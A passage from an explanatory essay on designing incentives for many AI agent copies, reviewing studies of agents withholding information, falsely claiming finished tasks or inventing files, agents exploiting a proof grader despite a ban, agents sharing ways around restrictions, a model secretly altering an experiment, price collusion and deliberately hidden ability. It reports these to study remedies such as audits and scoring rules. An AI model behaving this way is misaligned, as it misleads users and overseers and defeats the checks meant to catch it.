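| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

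Gemini 2.5 Flash shared information readily but was bad at asking for it. OpenAI's o3 had the opposite problem. Its copies reached 95% when software answered their requests, so they understood the task, but only 15% when they had to answer requests themselves.

The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. Its copies answered 95% of requests truthfully when they did everything themselves, yet the group's score fell by two thirds when software made the requests. If the copies were unwilling to share, they should have refused in the first case too. The large number of automatic requests may have changed their behaviour, in which case the test overstates how much they withhold in normal conditions.

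The evidence against o3 is stronger because its private notes also mention withholding information. Yadav and colleagues found explicit plans to withhold or bargain in 39% of o3's notes and in none of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 note called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Such notes may justify a choice rather than reveal its cause, but here they match what the copies of o3 did.

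This kind of withholding is deliberate, but it is not strategic in the economist's sense, because a selfish agent would have had no reason either to share or to refuse. Agents working as a team would have shared everything. The o3 copies seem to have treated the exchange as a negotiation, although the game had no market and nobody had to give anything up.

### Work that agents claim to have finished

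Agents also misreport to the people who give them work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed. For example, an agent might be asked to answer a question from a file when the tool for opening files was broken. It counted as honest if it mentioned the problem or disclosed where its answer really came from.

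| Obstacle | What the agent did without disclosing it | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken file-reading tool | Answered anyway | 62.5% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| File without the necessary information | Answered anyway | 76.4% | 55% and 90% |
| Unreadable file, with a similar one beside it | Used the similar file | 53.6% | 2.5% and 90% |
| No tool for downloading a file | Left out that the download had failed | 72.0% | 30% and 97.5% |
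| File that does not exist | Left out that the download had failed | 60.7% | 0% and 82.5% |

Some agents went further and invented the file, giving no hint that its contents were made up. They did this in 22% of tasks without a download tool and 45% of tasks where the file did not exist. GPT-5 reported the problem every time the file did not exist, but failed to report it in 72.5% of tasks without a download tool.

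The agents often had evidence that they had failed. In one case, an agent searched for the dose of a drug, recorded that it had found none and then gave a specific number with a plausible explanation, so this was more than a reading error. But nobody had offered the agents a reward for appearing successful or asked them to deceive anyone.

The agents usually did not report failures by default, but often did when the task's wording allowed or encouraged it. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options, which left little room to explain that a file would not open. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for the three models they studied most closely, the share of undisclosed failures fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. In a separate comparison, telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem reduced the share from 64–83% to 25–50%.

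In ordinary use, most tasks are possible, and false claims make up a smaller share of agents' reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those they told the customer that they had done the job. That is 36% of the failures and 6% of all conversations.

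How often agents claimed success after failing depended on the setting. They did so in 45% of failed airline tasks and about 47% of failed retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. (Advani gives a range of 44% to 52% in the paper's introduction.) In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the problem had gone away, agents claimed success in only 3% of their failures.

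The contrast suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can check the work. But telecom is the only such setting in the study, with 15 false claims, and its tasks differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways that could explain the contrast. Advani treats the link as a hypothesis.

How often models falsely claimed success also varied widely. GPT-5.2 did so in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Qwen writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it used this reasoning to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

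### False proofs in a shared library

A false report can do more harm when other agents can copy it. In September 2026, Google DeepMind described an experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. According to *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), the agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would earn no credit.

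The agents solved 37 problems in the first hour. One of them then found a way to make the automatic grader accept a false proof. The system added every accepted proof to the library, so other agents could read the false ones and learn the method. Within 27 minutes, the grader had accepted submissions for all 34 remaining problems.

About 14% of the agents used the trick to cheat, 9% without hesitation and 5% after first refusing. A larger share, 24%, objected. The other 62% never noticed the trick and kept working on problems that others had already closed.

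The agents that changed their minds had reasons based on payoffs. Each problem closed permanently once an agent had submitted an accepted answer, so honest work earned nothing if a cheating agent's answer was accepted first. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one agent that had seen false proofs go unpunished and concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

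The objectors warned other agents, filed reports and proposed repairs, and some stopped work in protest. None of this changed the results. Nobody read the complaints channel during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise whoever had submitted it. Stopping work also helped the cheats by leaving fewer honest agents to compete for the remaining problems.

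All 100 agents had the same weights, though each had its own workspace and mathematical persona. They still responded to the same temptation in opposite ways. The Next Web reports that the behaviour also appeared in other, independent runs, but the percentages come from one set-up with an unusually strong reward for being first.

Copies can also help one another to mislead the people in charge. Clark describes about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. They were supposed to look things up on the web without writing anything there, but they used the wiki to ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. Unlike the o3 copies, these agents shared information freely, but they used it to cheat on their task.

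### Can a listener spot the liar?

An orchestrator that receives reports from several agents can compare them. Anthropic tested whether Claude models do this. In each trial, a Claude model made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not see. Its only information came from four scripted scouts whose reports partly overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody had warned the model that a source might be unreliable.

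Because the scouts' views overlapped, it was possible to identify the liar. If two scouts repeatedly report that traffic on a road is moving, and a third who can see the same road reports that it has stopped, the listener should stop relying on the third. Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85% even as the lying scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better.

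Making agents more suspicious would not fully solve the problem. In the hidden-profile test, groups of agents often went wrong because they gave too little weight to a fact that only one member knew. A listener that dismisses any scout that disagrees with the others would make that mistake more often. Anthropic points out that people avoid choosing between general trust and general suspicion by trusting some sources more than others, partly based on reputation, which a new AI agent does not have.

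Shared errors can also mislead the listener. If two copies of an agent make the same mistake about the road, a third copy that reads the road correctly appears to be lying.

A single report is even harder to judge when there is nothing to compare it with. Advani asked five language models to read customer-service conversations and decide whether the agent had completed the task. Given one false claim of success and one real success, the best model would have rated the false claim as more suspicious only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Knowing exactly what the task required did not help that model. Newer models might do better, since the five included GPT-4o and o3-mini.

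Confident language misled these judges, which rated agents that admitted failure as less successful than agents that had also failed but claimed success. A simple statistical program learned which words and phrases tend to accompany false claims. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for a person to check, the program caught 72% of the false claims and the best language model caught 13%.

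### How much do payoffs explain?

Agents respond to payoffs in some settings. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with the same costs and the goal of maximising its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could talk privately, and matched one another's prices on a public list when they could not talk. Such collusion would also defeat VCG payments.

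Payoffs also affected withholding. When Yadav and colleagues paid copies for each piece they sent, the o3 groups' output almost tripled. But GPT-5 mini improved more with explicit instructions on what to do than with the bonus. Its copies already had the goal of maximising group revenue, so the instructions seem to have helped by making clear what that goal required.

Some misreporting may serve aims that nobody gave the agent. In a separate Anthropic study, a model that objected to an experiment secretly altered the work and disclosed this only when asked directly. Several other models made unauthorised changes but disclosed them.

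If the theory covers only an agent's immediate gains, false claims of finished work fit it least well. Guo and colleagues suggest two other causes. Training may reward answers that look helpful and complete more strongly than answers that admit a gap. Agents may also treat a tool's error message as a minor problem because nothing tells them to stop.

Under the first explanation, payoffs still matter, but earlier, during training. As with Prendergast's yes men, the reward would depend on the evaluator's impression. If the people or models that score answers in training can't tell a finished task from a confident claim to have finished it, the model will be rewarded for the claim. Advani's judges would make this mistake if a developer used them to score agents. The model could then keep making such claims in situations where it gains nothing by lying.

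None of these studies tested that explanation by changing the rewards in training and measuring the effect on false claims. If the explanation is right, giving all the copies in a firm the same goal would remove their reason to exaggerate what the truck is worth, but a copy that could not open the order book might still report a figure.

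## What can the designer of a system of many AI copies do about it?

A designer can change how copies exchange information or what they gain by being honest, but the right choice depends on why the copies are failing. Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies on their groups of ten copies, which could share 100 pieces of information freely. The first was to tell the copies to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and hand in each task as soon as it is complete. The second was to pay a copy a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of what a finished task earned, for every piece it sent. The third was to hide the other copies' earnings, the system's public messages and each copy's own earlier notes. The table gives the change in the number of finished tasks.

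| Model | Exact instructions | Bonus for sharing | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5 mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |

The bonus helped o3 most, because its copies had been withholding what they knew, but they still finished only half as many tasks as the simple program. It did little for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, whose copies already answered most requests. Hiding information from Sonnet 4's copies made them do worse, perhaps because they had used it to follow the group's progress. Yadav and colleagues ran each test only five times, so changes of a few per cent may be due to chance. Before choosing a remedy, a designer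 can look for the fault as they did, by letting software take over either the requests or the replies.

### Who should read and who should speak

Even if each copy can read its depot's orders at little cost, a firm can have too many copies do so. Suppose a hundred depots want the truck, reading one depot's orders costs 0.5, and the firm must decide in advance how many to read. It does best by reading 13, in which case the truck yields 92.9 on average, or 86.4 after costs. If all hundred copies read their orders, the truck yields 99.0 on average, but the reading costs 50. That leaves the firm with 49.0, slightly less than if it had read nothing and sent the truck to any depot.

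Unnecessary reading can also lead a team to a worse decision. In the tax problems that Park and colleagues studied, messages from members without decisive facts clearly harmed the decision only when those members had long documents to read. This suggests that a designer should try limiting what such members read before making the team smaller. But the designer often does not know in advance which documents matter.

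Park and colleagues also compared five ways of organising the conversation. Members can speak in a fixed order, choose the next speaker themselves or all answer at once. Alternatively, an orchestrator can question one member at a time or ask everyone the same question.

No arrangement was best in every case. When everybody knew one of the decisive facts from the start, teams whose members chose the next speaker scored 3.9 points higher in six legal collections than teams whose members all answered at once. When the team instead included an extra member with no decisive facts, they scored 9.8 points lower.

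Whether the copies should speak in turn or answer all at once also depends on which model makes the final decision. When one Qwen3 model did everything, teams did better by speaking in turn. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision from the Qwen3 copies' messages, answering all at once worked best. A likely reason is that a weaker decision-maker needs the members to combine facts for it, while a stronger one can do this itself and benefits from reports that do not repeat one another's mistakes.

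An orchestrator that questions members one by one needs to know what to ask. Its narrow questions did most harm when one member held nearly all the facts. Park and colleagues reduced this extra loss from 15.5 points to 5.9 by adding a list of the topics the member had facts about and an instruction to report on each. To do this, the designer doesn't need to know the facts but does need an index of which members have facts on which topics.

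### Talking first, or following a rule

Copies that act at the same time can block one another even when they have nothing to hide. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) studied this in *DPBench* with a classic computer science puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left, each waits for a neighbour and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

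The table shows what happened when all five agents were copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Change to the procedure | Runs with a deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Instruction to consider what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait a turn or two at times | 0% | 0.28 |
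| Rule on which fork each agent picks up first | 0% | 0.73 |

Agents choosing at random deadlocked in only 13% of runs, so the copies' similar choices probably contributed to their deadlocks. In a single round of messages, all five agents announce their plans at once and cannot respond to one another before acting. Further rounds let them settle on different actions, although they did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

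Three rounds require four to five times as many calls to the model. The rule about forks takes one paragraph in the prompt, adds no calls and produced more meals. It tells even-numbered agents to pick up the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. Like the different cut-offs for the two depots, it gives identical agents different instructions. But a designer can write such a rule only for a conflict she has foreseen, and talking may help with conflicts she has not foreseen.

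Hasan and BusiReddyGari tested these remedies mainly on one model and ran most of them only 20 times, so the true rate of deadlock after three rounds could be as high as 16%.

### Training a team on its decisions

A designer can also train copies together, reward them for the quality of their final decision, and let them learn how to communicate. Park and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and used GPT-5.5 to score the decisions.

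In one experiment, an orchestrator and its team members trained on commercial contracts. Their average score on 36 other contract problems rose from 12.0% to 22.4%. Before training, the orchestrator questioned every member in 81% of cases. Afterwards it did so in every case, although nobody had rewarded it for this.

The habit of questioning every member carried over to a different kind of document, but most of the benefit did not. On 26 problems about merger agreements, the trained orchestrator questioned everybody every time, compared with 20 times before training, yet the average score rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%. Questioning everybody is evidently not enough if the members cannot find or use the facts in an unfamiliar document.

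A second experiment, with financial documents and no orchestrator, generalised better. Training raised the score of teams of four on new problems from 33.5% to 41.1%, although the training problems from that collection involved only two or three members. More members spoke, but the share of decisive facts they mentioned did not clearly rise. Park and colleagues report only one training run for each experiment, so another run might turn out differently.

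This remedy is only as good as the score, so where possible the designer should score verifiable results, such as whether the repaired program works.

### Rewarding each copy for what it adds

Training on the team's result gives every copy a reason to be honest, but it does not show which copy helped. The designer can instead set each copy's reward equal to its marginal contribution, which is the team's result minus what it would have been without that copy.

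Suppose the south depot honestly reports that the truck is worth 60 to it, and the dispatcher assumes 50 for any depot that does not report. Without the north copy's report, the truck goes south and yields 60. If the truck is worth 80 to the north depot, an honest report brings it north and earns the copy 20. If the truck is worth only 30 there, an honest report leaves it in the south and earns the copy nothing. If the copy claimed 80 instead, the truck would go north and yield 30 rather than 60, and the copy would lose 30.

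A manager would gain or lose the same amounts under the VCG rule, where she would pay 60 to take a truck worth 80 or 30 to her depot. In both schemes, the manager or copy receives the decision's value to the whole group minus an amount that their own report cannot affect. But a manager already has her depot's profit, while a copy may have no stake in the result until the designer gives it one. A score used in training is also not money, so awarding it does not create the surpluses and deficits that make payments that encourage truthful reports awkward between firms.

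The firm must measure what the truck actually yields, because if it calculates the contribution from the reports, the copy that falsely claims 80 appears to have added 20. The firm can use a rough estimate of what the result would have been without the copy. A poor estimate makes the reward less informative, but it gives the copy no reason to lie as long as the copy cannot influence the estimate. A more exact figure may require running the team again without each member in turn, which means a hundred extra runs for a hundred copies.

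The subtraction matters most in large groups. Suppose a hundred copies make contributions that vary independently and by the same amount. The group's total has a hundred times the variance of one copy's contribution, so a copy rewarded with the total would need roughly a hundred times as many trials to learn which way of reporting works better.

*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) applies the same principle to actions that agents can adjust by small amounts. Suppose two machines should together produce 10 units, and the planner's loss is the square of any shortfall. The first machine also has a private cost equal to the square of its output. If each produces 4, the total is 2 short. The planner then offers each machine 4 per extra unit, the rate at which extra output would reduce the loss. An extra unit costs the first machine 8, so it cuts its output, while the second, which has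 no costs, produces more. The first ends at 0 and the second at 10, and the planner never learns the first machine's costs.

Grassi proves that this works when the planner knows the exact loss and the loss is smooth with a single lowest point. The proof therefore excludes indivisible choices, such as which depot to send a whole truck to. It also does not cover agents that try to manipulate the prices while they are still adjusting. The supporting evidence comes from numerical experiments, in which the computation needed for each round of adjustment grew almost in proportion to the number of agents, up to ten million.

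### Scoring a forecast

Some reports are forecasts, such as the chance that a lorry will arrive on time. A scoring rule rewards or penalises a forecast once the outcome is known, and it is proper if an honest forecast gives the best expected score. The best-known example, the Brier score, penalises a forecast r by (1 − r)² if the event happens and by r² if it does not.

Suppose a copy believes that the lorry has a 70% chance of being on time. If it reports 70%, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 100% raises this to 0.30, and reporting 50% raises it to 0.25. In general, reporting r when the belief is p adds (r − p)² to the expected penalty, so the penalty is lowest when the copy reports what it believes. This depends on squaring the distance between forecast and outcome. If the penalty were the distance itself, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for reporting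 70% but 0.30 for reporting 100%, and the copy would do better by claiming to be certain.

A scoring rule can fail if the forecast also determines who gets the work. Suppose an orchestrator gives a job to any copy that reports at least an 80% chance of success, and getting the job is worth 0.1 to the copy. A copy that believes its chance is 70% adds only 0.01 to its expected penalty by claiming 80%. To deter that copy, the designer would have to multiply all the penalties by more than ten, and a copy that believes its chance is 79% would still gain by exaggerating.

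*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies this conflict and proposes a rule called audited pivot scoring. In one experiment, a language model first forms a belief about its answer, then submits its final confidence under one of three published rules. The report has no stakes under the first rule, affects only which answer the platform selects under the second, and is scored with a Brier score under the third. Comparing these reports separates what the model believes from what the rule leads it to say.

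### Checking one report in five

No later event reveals whether a copy read all the orders, so somebody has to check. Suppose a copy that falsely claims to have read them all gains 1 if nobody checks its report and loses 4 if somebody does. If the firm checks a share q of reports at random, the expected gain from lying is (1 − q) − 4q, or 1 − 5q. This is zero when the firm checks one report in five, so if it checks slightly more than that, a copy that lies can expect to lose. If the penalty is 19 instead of 4, the firm only needs to check slightly more than one report in twenty.

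This assumes that checks always find false claims. If they find only half, the firm has to check two reports in five. If they find fewer than one in five, even checking every report will not deter a lie at this penalty.

Choosing what to check can save a lot of work. In Advani's study of customer service, a word-counting program flagged 10% of conversations, and these contained 72% of the false claims of success, whereas a random 10% would contain about 10% of them. At a penalty of 4, checking the flagged conversations would be more than enough to deter lying, unless the copies learned to avoid the phrases the program looks for.

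Penalties do not prevent mistakes that a copy does not know it is making. A copy that has misread the orders will send the same figure whether or not it expects a check. Random checks on one report in five will correct at most a fifth of such mistakes, so a firm whose copies are honest but careless needs them to read orders more accurately more than it needs penalties.

### What can a penalty do to a copy?

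The audit calculation also assumes that losing 4 matters to the copy. A copy has no savings or career, and it may have stopped running before anyone checks its report.

The simplest penalty is a number in the prompt. Yadav and colleagues used a bonus of this kind, and it changed what the o3 copies did even though the dollars were simulated. Several other models hardly responded. Stated penalties may also stop working if nobody applies them, as in Google DeepMind's experiment with false proofs.

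Training changes the weights so that later copies are less likely to make the kind of report that was penalised. This works even if the copy that made the false report is no longer running or doesn't care about the penalty, and one correction reaches every copy that uses the new weights. But training can correct only the false reports that the checks find. If the checker always misses one kind of false claim, copies that make it will score well, and training will make the claim more common.

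The designer can also change what an agent is allowed to do later. In Tian's theory, access to tools, computing power and future deployment can be used to reward or discipline an agent for its current conduct. This gives an agent a reason to be honest only if it looks ahead and values that access. A copy that will run for only an hour may have little to lose, especially if, like the ordinary models that Hao and Ho tested, it does not regard other copies as itself.

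Taking away a copy's access can protect the firm even if it deters nobody, because a copy that cannot dispatch the truck cannot send it to the wrong depot. Replacing the copy is less dependable, because a fresh copy will have the same fault if the fault lies in the weights. The fresh copy may do better if something in the old one's context caused the problem.

### Copies as checkers of one another

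Using one copy to check another takes little effort, but the check can miss errors that both copies make. The check is more independent if the second copy sees the original documents but not the first copy's reasoning. Evidence that no model produced, such as the truck's location record, may be better still.

Peer prediction is meant to work without such evidence, by scoring reports against one another. Suppose two copies report whether each of many roads is clear or blocked. Half the roads are blocked, and each copy judges a road correctly 90% of the time. If the designer gives each copy 1 point whenever their reports on a road match, honest copies with independent errors average 0.82 points per road, but copies that always report "clear" get 1.

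The designer can prevent this by subtracting 1 whenever a copy's report on one road matches its partner's report on a different road. Two copies that always say "clear" now earn nothing. Honest copies match on half of these comparisons, so they earn 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. This scheme can give people who look at the roads separately a good reason to report what they see.

For copies, this scoring method may reward agreement instead of accuracy. If both copies make exactly the same mistakes, their reports on the same road always match and they earn 0.5, although they are no more accurate than before. They would also earn 0.5 by calling only the odd-numbered roads blocked, without looking at any road. People would probably have to agree on such a trick beforehand, but copies with the same weights might arrive at it separately. A copy that judges a road correctly when its partner is wrong scores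 lower than if it had made the same mistake. Training on these scores could therefore make copies better at predicting one another's reports instead of judging the roads.

### From proofs to working systems

Much of the recent work that applies mechanism design to AI agents consists of proofs. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, consider agents whose goals and abilities the designer does not know. Their theory relies on agents being able to hide abilities but not fake them. For example, a copy that can solve at most 60 test problems could deliberately solve fewer, but not more. They prove a version of the revelation principle for this case. They also give conditions under which asking agents what they believe about other agents' beliefs can help keep them honest.

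Comparing copies may be a poor way to discover hidden ability. If they all deliberately solve only 60 problems when they could solve more, their results will appear to confirm one another.

Another of their examples links agents' rewards so that the agents compete. But competition can fail as a safeguard. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that language models setting prices have raised them above the competitive level without being told to collude, as simpler learning programs did earlier. It also describes an auction in which several models help write one text. Each model submits a bid and its probabilities for the next token, and the mechanism combines the probabilities and sets the payments.

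Sinchaisri and Wang add numerical comparisons to their proofs. When workers agree with the firm about the direction in which to adjust, publishing the firm's whole forecast at the start captures most of the possible gain. More elaborate designs help more when workers may want to move in opposite directions. The model is of human workers, so its results may not hold for AI copies.

Drawing on economics, Rauba and colleagues suggest closer monitoring and rewards tied to results when an agent's actions are hidden, and stricter tests before delegation when its goals are hidden. Trials with real models provide more direct evidence, and they give designers a reason to be careful with proofs. In the auction in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, for example, one model always bid truthfully and another hardly ever did. A designer who changes the model therefore has to test the mechanism again,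 even if its rules stay the same.
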